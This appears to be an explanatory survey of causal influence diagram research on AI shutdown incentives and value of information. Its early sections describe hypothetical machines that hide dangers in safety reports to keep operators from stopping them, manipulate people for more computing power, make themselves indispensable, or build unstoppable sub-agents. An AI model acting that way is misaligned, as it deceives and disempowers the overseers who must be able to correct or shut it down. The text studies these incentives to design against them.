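- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not harm the human on average, so E[U under do(S = 0)] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral level of utility.

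Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected utility is at least 0 if the system is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Suppose the human could expect a better result from shutdown than from the system's policy in some situation. A vigilant human would then request shutdown and an obedient system would shut down, so the policy would have the same result as shutdown, which is a contradiction. The policy is therefore at least as good as shutdown in every situation, and caution guarantees that shutdown is worth at least 0 on average.

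Vigilance depends on why the human makes mistakes. Suppose a harmful action in the stop-button model has a utility of −50 instead of −3. If the operator can see whether the action is harmful but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, following the instructions has an expected utility of 0.72 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.28. The machine is obedient and cautious, but the operator is not vigilant, so benefit is not guaranteed.

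Now suppose that the operator never presses the wrong button but relies on a test that is wrong 10% of the time. After a reassuring result, the action is still harmful with probability 0.027, and continuing is worth −0.38 on average. A vigilant operator would therefore tell the machine to stop, which is worth 0, regardless of what the test showed.

The condition of caution rules out harm by systems that make themselves indispensable. Suppose a system has taken control of an electricity network, so that letting it continue does people 1 unit of harm but shutting it down would do them 2. A vigilant human would not ask it to stop, so without the caution condition the system could harm people without ever disobeying.

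The three conditions still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human does not have to stop it, because its overall effect is beneficial.

They also compare obedience with what they call shutdown alignment, where a system shuts down whenever doing so would make the human better off, whether or not the human asks. Their chatbot could achieve this by manipulating users into requesting the opposite of what they want and then doing the opposite of what they request. Users would get the right outcome only if the chatbot understood their values. If a user simply wanted the chatbot to do as it was told, this policy would give a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

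An obedient system that ensures vigilance does not have this weakness. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy needs exactly these two properties to remain at least as good as shutdown when the human's values and behaviour change, provided the change does not make the human less vigilant.

### Paying for compliance

Designers could try to make the machine obey by rewarding obedience. Suppose it earns 1 for continuing when told to continue, 0.5 for stopping when told to stop, and 0 for disobeying. Every optimal policy then obeys. The instruction now has its own arrow to the reward, so it is requisite even if the machine can see whether the action is harmful.

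But suppose the machine also writes the safety report the operator relies on. If it reports honestly, the operator tells it to continue 74% of the time and to stop 26% of the time, so its average reward is 0.74 + 0.13 = 0.87. If it hides every danger, the operator always tells it to continue, and its reward is 1. It obeys in both cases, but misleading the operator reduces the benefit to people from 0.66 to 0.2. If the designers instead set the reward for stopping to 2, the machine would get more reward by exaggerating the danger, and no work would get done.

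This is an instrumental control incentive, which means that the agent can affect its own utility by way of some variable X, here the instruction. Everitt and colleagues define it with a nested counterfactual. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent made decision d. Then U with X set to X_d is the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else continued to follow from the agent's actual decision. Given the agent's observations **pa**, X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy,

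E[U with X set to X_d | **pa**] ≠ E[U | **pa**]

for some alternative decision d.

This can be applied to the safety report by treating obedience as built in and having the agent decide whether to report honestly or hide danger. Hiding danger is the only optimal policy, with an expected reward of 1. If the instruction were instead the one an honest report would have produced, the expected reward would be 0.87. Because these rewards differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

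Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits this incentive on X if and only if there is a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. The test is sound because X_d is the same as X if the decision can't influence X, and changing X doesn't change the utility if X can't influence it.

In the original stop-button diagram, the instruction comes before the only decision, so there is no path from the decision to the instruction. An analyst who left the safety report out of the diagram would therefore miss the incentive to influence the operator. The analyst should include every way the system could influence the operator before the operator gives the instruction.

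An agent can benefit from controlling a variable that it cannot influence. In the original model, the machine would benefit from controlling the operator's accuracy, since perfect instructions would raise its expected reward from 0.66 to 0.8. Everitt and colleagues call this value of control. It is not an instrumental control incentive, because the machine's decision cannot affect an instruction it has already received.

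An instrumental control incentive is not always harmful. A machine whose reward matched the human's utility might influence the instruction by giving the operator better information. The path test cannot distinguish this from deception, so the analyst has to look at which instructions the reward favours.

### Indifference methods

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three approaches to preventing agents from resisting shutdown. The agent can be uncertain about its reward, as in CIRL. It can behave as if shutdown will never happen, as some learning algorithms do, or designers can change its reward so that it is indifferent to shutdown.

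When the human requests shutdown, utility indifference gives the agent a compensatory reward equal to what it would otherwise have expected to earn. In the compliance example, the designers could give a reward of 1 for stopping as well as for continuing. The agent would then receive 1 whatever the operator said, and would have no reason to mislead them.

Small incentives can upset this balance. Carey considers a simple version in which the agent receives compensation only after reaching the situation where the button works. If avoiding that situation is slightly worse for the agent, it lets the human stop it. If avoiding it is slightly better, perhaps because the agent can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button. Making the agent exactly indifferent between all its options doesn't solve the problem, because it then has no reason under its objective to choose one over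 another.

Causal indifference instead changes how the designers score a policy. They calculate its normal reward with the instruction set to "continue" and its shutdown reward with the instruction set to "stop", and add the two:

E[normal reward | do(H = 1)] + E[shutdown reward | do(H = 0)]

The agent cannot improve this score by changing which instruction the human gives, because both instructions are set by intervention, but it still gains by preparing for each. Carey's thesis treats several proposals for safe AI as path-specific objectives of this kind. These objectives remove an instrumental control incentive by ignoring the agent's influence along a chosen path.

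Removing the agent's incentive to influence an instruction does not prevent the agent from influencing it as a side effect. It also removes a reason for the agent to keep the operator well informed.

### How the methods compare

Carey and Everitt analyse utility indifference, causal indifference and CIRL, and add their own method, constrained optimisation. The table shows what each method achieves if its assumptions hold.

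| Method | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | vigilance, caution, and obedience to requests that actually occur | the agent may create other agents that cannot be stopped |
| Causal indifference | obedience, vigilance and caution | the agent may not keep the human informed |
| CIRL | shutdown when the human would be better off | the agent may ignore instructions if its prior is wrong |
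| Constrained optimisation | obedience, vigilance and caution | the designers must know the human's utility |

Both indifference methods depend heavily on their assumptions, including that an agent with no interest in influencing the human's request will leave the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which an agent using either method manipulates the human. The agent then obeys, but the human may no longer ask it to stop when they should. The human's expected utility is −0.25, which is no better than shutdown.

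Utility indifference also requires that the agent can still obey at the second decision, whatever it did at the first. Causal indifference uses a score that already penalises an agent for leaving itself unable to shut down, so it requires only that some obedient policy exists.

The assumptions for CIRL include that the system can work out the human's values from its observations and that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the system manipulates an operator, which distorts the operator's report, and then tries to correct for the distortion. If its prior favours the wrong model of the operator, the expected utility is −2/3. A system that left the operator alone and followed the report would get 2/3 in either case.

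Constrained optimisation maximises any chosen reward, but only over policies that satisfy all three conditions, so it succeeds whenever such a policy exists. However, the definitions of vigilance and caution use the human's true utility. Designers who knew that utility could train the system to maximise it directly, and would have much less need for a stop button.

Carey and Everitt therefore see their definitions as a target for more practical methods. For example, AI advisers could help the human stay vigilant by debating a plan, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. They do not show that any of these methods comes close enough to the target to ensure safety.

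### What shutdown tests can show

A tester can tell a trained system, such as a language model, to stop in the middle of a task. If it carries on, its policy is not obedient. Stopping in every test is weaker evidence that the policy is obedient, because obedience requires the system to stop with probability 1. For example, 300 independent tests without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 1%.

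In the stop-button model, a machine that follows the operator and a machine that relies on its own view of the harm behave identically whenever the operator is right. To tell them apart, a tester has to include instructions to stop actions that the machine has good reason to consider harmless.

Training on behaviour has a similar limitation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that says whatever its evaluators would judge true can earn the same reward as an honest one. The theorem is about honesty, but feedback about behaviour also cannot distinguish an obedient policy from another that behaves identically throughout training.

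A shutdown test measures the trained policy, not the incentive that produced it. A system might disobey because its training rewarded finishing tasks, because it misunderstood the instruction, or because training did not reach an optimal policy.

To study the incentive, an experimenter again has to retrain the system under changed conditions. If the system is responding to the incentive in the stop-button model, it should follow the operator less as its own information about harm improves, and stop following the operator if the operator's accuracy during training falls below about 57%. A system that still obeys under both changes must be doing so for some other reason.

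## Systems that make several decisions

A machine that takes orders from an operator usually acts many times, and each action may depend on what it has seen and done before. The tests in the previous sections cover a single decision, but when an agent makes several, the value of an observation at one decision can depend on the rules the agent follows at the others.

Suppose a program chooses every morning and every evening whether to charge a delivery robot. It earns 1 if it charges the robot exactly once that day and 0 otherwise. Both times it sees whether the date is odd or even, which are equally likely, and in the evening it also knows what it did in the morning. The diagram has these arrows:

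- date → morning choice and date → evening choice
- morning choice → evening choice
- morning choice → reward ← evening choice

The date is unrelated to batteries, but its value to the morning decision depends on the evening rule. If the evening rule is to charge on even dates whatever happened in the morning, the program should charge in the morning only on odd dates. It then always earns 1, compared with 0.5 if it can't see the date in the morning, so the date is worth 0.5. If the evening rule is to charge whenever the robot missed its morning charge, the date is worth nothing. A program that chooses both rules can always earn 1 without using the date, so the date's value of information in the full problem is 0.

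When applied to the morning choice, the single-decision test counts the path date → evening choice → reward as open, because the program does not observe the evening choice in the morning. The test therefore indicates that the date may have value, although no model with this diagram gives it any. So with several decisions the test is no longer complete, but it is still sound, because an observation with no open path has no value whatever the agent does elsewhere.

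### Treating the problem as one decision

An analyst can avoid the difficulty by drawing the choice of the whole policy as the only decision, as Everitt and colleagues do for Markov decision processes. The morning and evening choices then become chance nodes that follow the chosen policy. This works only for questions about variables whose values the agent knows before it picks a policy. For example, an order to stop that arrives halfway through the task has no arrow into the choice of policy, so the test would find no response incentive even if every optimal policy obeyed the order.

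The other simplification is to fix the rules at all decisions except one. The fixed decisions then become ordinary chance nodes with known functions. This suits a system whose other components are already in use and will not change. The single-decision definitions apply exactly, but only for those fixed rules. In the charging example, knowing the date when making the morning decision is worth 0.5 under one evening rule and 0 under another.

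### What a later decision may forget

Analysing all the decisions together requires knowing what the agent remembers. An agent has perfect recall if its decisions can be ordered so that, at each one, it observes all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. The charging program has perfect recall. A weaker condition, called solubility or sufficient recall, lets the agent forget things that no longer matter.

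*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* contrasts three small diagrams, which Carey explains in his thesis:

- **Perfect recall:** the second decision observes the first decision and the observation behind it.
- **Soluble without perfect recall:** the second decision does not observe O₁, an earlier observation. It can affect only one utility, U₂, and O₁ gives no information about U₂ beyond what the second decision already observes.
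- **Insoluble:** two decisions affect the same utility, and neither observes the other.

The formal definition adds a new parent Πᵢ to each decision Dᵢ, representing the agent's choice of rule there. A diagram is soluble if the decisions have an order in which, for every Dᵢ,

Π₁, …, Πᵢ₋₁ ⊥ **U**(Dᵢ) | Dᵢ and its observations

where **U**(Dᵢ) is the set of utilities downstream of Dᵢ. In other words, the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. It can therefore work backwards, solving the last decision first.

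*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) illustrates this backward method with a consumer's savings. The consumer spends part of their money in one period and invests the rest for the next. A consumer who starts with 60, earns 40 and spends 70 has 30 left, as does one who starts with 50, earns 40 and spends 60. With the same return and the same later income, both face the same second choice, so a consumer who knows their current balance can forget the first period.

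If the charging program instead forgets its morning choice, the diagram becomes insoluble, because the best evening rule depends on the morning rule and vice versa. Improving one rule at a time can then miss the best pair of rules. Suppose a single morning charge earns 1, a single evening charge earns 0.5 and anything else earns 0. A program that charges only in the evening cannot improve by changing just one rule, because it would then charge twice or not at all and earn 0. According to *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026), one established solver assumes perfect recall, and another may miss the global optimum in some diagrams with limited memory.

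A causal influence diagram also cannot represent every kind of forgetting. A driver may reach a junction without remembering whether they have already passed it, and so face the same decision twice. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) covers such cases with decision trees. It defines the value of information as a ratio instead of a difference. For the coin in Carey's guessing game, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. Unlike the difference, the ratio stays the same if one multiplies every utility by ten.

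### Removing links one at a time

For soluble diagrams, Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen's criterion extends the minimal reduction to several decisions:

1. Run the single-decision test on one information link, and delete the link if it is nonrequisite.
2. Repeat with the remaining links, including those that passed earlier, until no more can go.

The repetition matters because deleting a link at one decision can close a path that made an observation look useful at another. For example, suppose the charging program also sees the electricity price in the evening, and the price affects its reward. The table shows which links remain after each round.

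| Information link | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| date → morning choice | stays | deleted |
| date → evening choice | deleted | |
| price → evening choice | stays | stays |
| morning choice → evening choice | stays | stays |

In the first round, the date passes the test for the morning choice because the evening choice might depend on it. It fails the test for the evening choice because its only other route to the reward runs through the morning choice, which the program remembers. The link from the date to the evening choice is therefore deleted. The date's only remaining route to the reward is through the morning choice itself, so the second round deletes the link from the date to the morning choice. The price stays because it affects the reward directly.

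*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* proves that an observed chance node has positive value at a decision in some model of the diagram if and only if its link to that decision remains after nonrequisite links are repeatedly removed. To test a variable that the agent does not observe, an analyst first adds a link from it to the decision and checks that the diagram is still soluble. The paper's implementation of the removal procedure is in PyCID.

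One example is a machine that receives a suggested action from a human at each step and observes nothing else. None of the links from suggestions to decisions can be removed, because each suggestion depends on circumstances that also affect later rewards. Every suggestion may therefore be worth observing. The same holds in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the human's actions also change the state of the world directly.

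The theorem does not cover the value of remembering a past decision. In the reduced charging diagram, the link from the morning choice to the evening choice remains, but remembering the morning choice has no value because that choice no longer depends on anything. The program can fix the morning choice in advance and choose an evening rule to suit it.

### Why every surviving link can matter

The construction that proves completeness for a single decision can fail when there are several, because a later decision may achieve the same result as the earlier one. Suppose an agent sees a coin, makes a first choice, and later writes a report, earning 1 if the report matches the coin. If it can still see the coin when it writes the report, it can earn the 1 without making its first choice depend on the coin.

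The 2022 proof overcomes this by giving the later decision a second task. In a version of its two-decision example, the agent first chooses which page of a two-page book to open. Each page contains a random digit, 0 or 1. The agent sees the digit on the chosen page, then reports a page number and a digit. It earns 1 if the digit is correct for the reported page, and another 1 if the page number matches the coin.

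An agent that sees the coin before choosing can open the matching page and earn 2. An agent that sees the coin only after choosing opens the right page half the time. When it opens the wrong page, it can no longer open the other one, so its best option is to report the page that matches the coin and guess the digit, which earns 1.5 on average. Its best expected utility is therefore 1.75, so seeing the coin before opening the book is worth 0.25.

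For larger diagrams, the proof records such tasks in a tree of systems. Each system contains a control path and an info path, which together make one observation useful at one decision, and a path to that decision from each collider on the info path. If any of these paths passes through another decision, the proof adds a system to the tree to give the agent a reason to pass the information on there. In the book example, the first system concerns the coin and the choice of page. Its control path runs through the report, so a second system, based on the digits in the book, gives the agent a reason to report the page it opened.

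The paths may overlap, which would make one variable do several jobs at once. The proof therefore works in a new diagram with separate copies of such variables, and relates it to the original by an influence-diagram homomorphism. This is a map from the new nodes to the original ones that meets four conditions:

- Each decision, chance node or utility maps to a node of the same type.
- Each arrow either maps to an arrow in the original or joins two copies of the same node.
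- Every copy of a decision has links from all copies of the original decision's observations.
- Any two copies of the same decision have a link between them.

Each model on the new diagram then corresponds to a model on the original. In the original model, each chance or decision node holds the values of all its copies, and each utility is the sum of its copies. The last two conditions ensure that the agent has the same information in both models, so every policy has a counterpart with the same expected utility. Therefore, if an observation has positive value in the new model, the matching observation has positive value in the original.

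The researchers copy variables until each serves only one purpose, and delete unnecessary arrows other than information links. The new diagram is soluble if the original is, so they can solve the model backwards from the last decision. To reach the maximum utility, the last decision has to pass on its information. Given that it does, the decision before it must do the same, and so on back to the decision of interest, which must use the observation in question.

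### When the agent has forgotten something useful

In insoluble diagrams, remembering a past decision can have value. Suppose a program sees a random bit in the morning and stores one bit in memory. In the evening it sees only its memory and must report the original bit:

- original bit → stored bit → report
- original bit → reward ← report

The program can always be right by storing the original bit and reading it back. Without its memory, it is right half the time, so the stored bit is worth 0.5. The diagram is insoluble because the best evening rule depends on whether the program stored the bit unchanged or reversed. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* opens with essentially this example, and no earlier criterion settled whether the stored bit could be material.

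Diagrams that are not soluble arise whenever memory is limited and the agent controls what goes into it. The models that Benthall and Lujan propose can include memory formation in the decision problem, without assuming that the agent forms its beliefs rationally. An analyst who models memory this way can no longer assume that the diagram is soluble.

In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published the strongest known criterion for ruling out value of information in insoluble diagrams. It uses the fact that some optimal policy never randomises. Under such a policy, what is observed at a decision determines the decision, so if all those observations are known, the criterion treats the decision as known too. In the reduced charging diagram, the morning choice has no observations left, so it counts as known from the start. That closes the path from the morning choice to the reward, so the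 criterion correctly removes the link that the previous procedure kept.

In general, the analyst selects some decisions and a set of observations to remove from them. There must be an order in which every selected decision comes after its own observations and before anything it affects. Two independence conditions must also hold:

- Given the selected decisions, the observations they keep and everything these determine, the rules for those decisions carry no further information about the outcome.
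- Given the earlier decisions and kept observations, each kept observation is independent of the earlier rules, the earlier removed observations and certain hidden variables.

Finally, the agent must be able to fill in suitable values for the missing observations from what it still sees.

Carey, Lee and Evans studied whether all these conditions are necessary. They proved that each observation is material in at least one model if every decision can affect the outcome, every observation passes the single-decision test, and the first independence condition fails for every observation in the diagram. The result covers remembered decisions, such as the stored bit above.

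The proof has to prevent the agent from sending information by unintended routes. Suppose a coin determines which page of the two-page book is open. At the first decision, the agent sees the coin and the digit on the open page, and leaves a note. At the final decision, it sees only the coin and the note, and earns 1 for reporting a page number with its correct digit. If the note can hold only one bit, the agent can write down the digit and use the coin to recover the page number. If it can't see the coin at the final decision, it can't tell which page the digit came from, and the best expected utility falls from 1 to 0.75. The construction for single decisions would use one hidden bit instead of a book. The agent could then work out the hidden bit at the first decision and write it in the note, which would make the coin unnecessary at the final decision.

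### Where the construction breaks down

The other conditions are harder to handle. In one diagram from Carey, Lee and Evans, the agent also observes a second variable that copies the coin when it makes the final decision, so it could read the page number there. They address this by making the copy wrong 1% of the time. The agent earns 10 for a correct digit and 1 for naming the page that the copy indicates. With the coin, it always gets the digit right and matches the copy 99% of the time, for an expected utility of 10.99. Without the coin, it can follow the copy, but it then sometimes gives the wrong page for the digit, which lowers its expected utility to 10.95, so the coin is material.

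The solution fails once the diagram has two further decisions that pass the copy on. The agent can choose them so that they are equal when the coin shows 0 and different when it shows 1. At the final decision, the agent compares the two and recovers the coin's value, so it earns the maximum of 11 without observing the coin there. Another model with the same diagram might still make the coin material, but the researchers did not find one.

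The 2024 paper therefore left open whether Lee and Bareinboim's criterion is complete, and nobody appears to have published a complete criterion for insoluble diagrams since. For now, an analyst with an insoluble diagram can trust the existing criteria when they rule out value, but a link they don't rule out may still have no value in any model compatible with the diagram. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats the choice of which variables to observe as part of a wider task in which the agent also learns where to intervene.

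### Response incentives at one of several decisions

Whether a variable X has a response incentive at a decision D also depends on the rules used at the other decisions. Carey defines four variants of the response incentive. For each, one takes a policy for the whole problem, fixes its rules at every decision except D, and asks whether X has a response incentive in the resulting single-decision model.

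- **A-pre-optimal:** the incentive is present for every policy, optimal or not.
- **A-optimal:** it is present for every optimal policy.
- **E-optimal:** it is present for at least one optimal policy.
- **E-pre-optimal:** it is present for at least one policy of any kind.

Each variant implies the next, so the first is the strongest. The same definitions work for instrumental control incentives, and Carey illustrates them with a combination lock. An agent sets two dials, one after the other, and earns 1 if they show 9–9. If it sets the first dial to 9, it needs the second to show 9, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial. If it sets the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second dial shows. The incentive is therefore present under every optimal policy but not under every policy.

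This becomes an example of a response incentive if the second digit of the combination is random and the agent sees it before setting the second dial. An agent that has set the first dial to 9 must copy the digit, but one that has set it to 8 can ignore the digit. If the agent instead earned 1 for each correct dial, it would have to copy the digit however it had set the first dial.

The charging program illustrates the weaker variants. One optimal policy charges in the morning on odd dates and in the evening on even dates. With that evening rule fixed, the morning choice must respond to the date. Another optimal policy always charges in the morning and never in the evening, and with that evening rule fixed, the date is irrelevant to the morning choice. If an evening charge cost 0.1, every optimal policy would always charge in the morning, and only a suboptimal evening rule could make the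 date useful for the morning choice.

| Variable and decision | Every policy | Every optimal policy | Some optimal policy | Some policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second digit at the second dial, reward for each dial | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second digit at the second dial, reward only for opening | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Date at the morning charge | no | no | yes | yes |
| Date at the morning charge, with a cost in the evening | no | no | no | yes |

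An auditor who wants to rule out unfair behaviour should be concerned about all four variants, since even under the weakest, some rules elsewhere in the system would make it optimal to respond to a protected attribute. A designer who wants a machine to respond to instructions needs the incentive to hold for at least every optimal policy, because a machine with only an E-optimal incentive may learn an optimal policy that ignores the instructions.

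### A rule for ruling out all four

Carey proves that one graphical test can exclude every variant:

1. Choose one decision D, and redraw all the others as chance nodes with the same incoming arrows.
2. Run the single-decision response incentive test for X and D.
3. If the test finds no incentive, none of the four variants is present at D in any model with the diagram.
4. Repeat for each of the other decisions.

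The rule works because a chance node can have any function, including any decision rule the agent might follow at that node, so the test covers all policies at once. For the same reason, the test is complete for the weakest variant but can give false positives for the other three, as it does for the date in the charging example.

Suppose a machine acts twice and receives an order before each action. It also observes the state of its surroundings, which includes everything that affects both the orders and the rewards. The first order is nonrequisite for the first action because the machine already knows the state. The order's only outgoing arrow leads to that action, so the test finds no path. The machine therefore doesn't need to follow the first order, whatever rule it uses for the second action.

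Now suppose the machine still remembers the first order when it chooses its second action. The order then has an open path to the reward through the second action, so the test no longer rules out an incentive at the first action. For example, the machine's rule for the second action might be to undo the first action if it went against the order, and obeying from the start could then be worthwhile.

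Repeatedly removing links gives a more precise answer in this case. The procedure deletes the link from the first order to the second action, then the link from the first order to the first action. Some optimal policy uses only the remaining links. If that policy's rules are fixed at every decision except one, its rule for that decision is still optimal and does not respond to the order. This excludes the A-pre-optimal and A-optimal variants, but not the two weaker ones. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* leaves extending its proof techniques to response incentives for future work.

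An analyst with a complete numerical model can check the variants directly, but needs more than a single solution. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* explains that exact algorithms for diagrams with limited memory may return one optimal strategy without finding the others. If an algorithm returned only the charging policy that alternates by date, the analyst might conclude that the program has to use the date, although it could do equally well by charging every morning.
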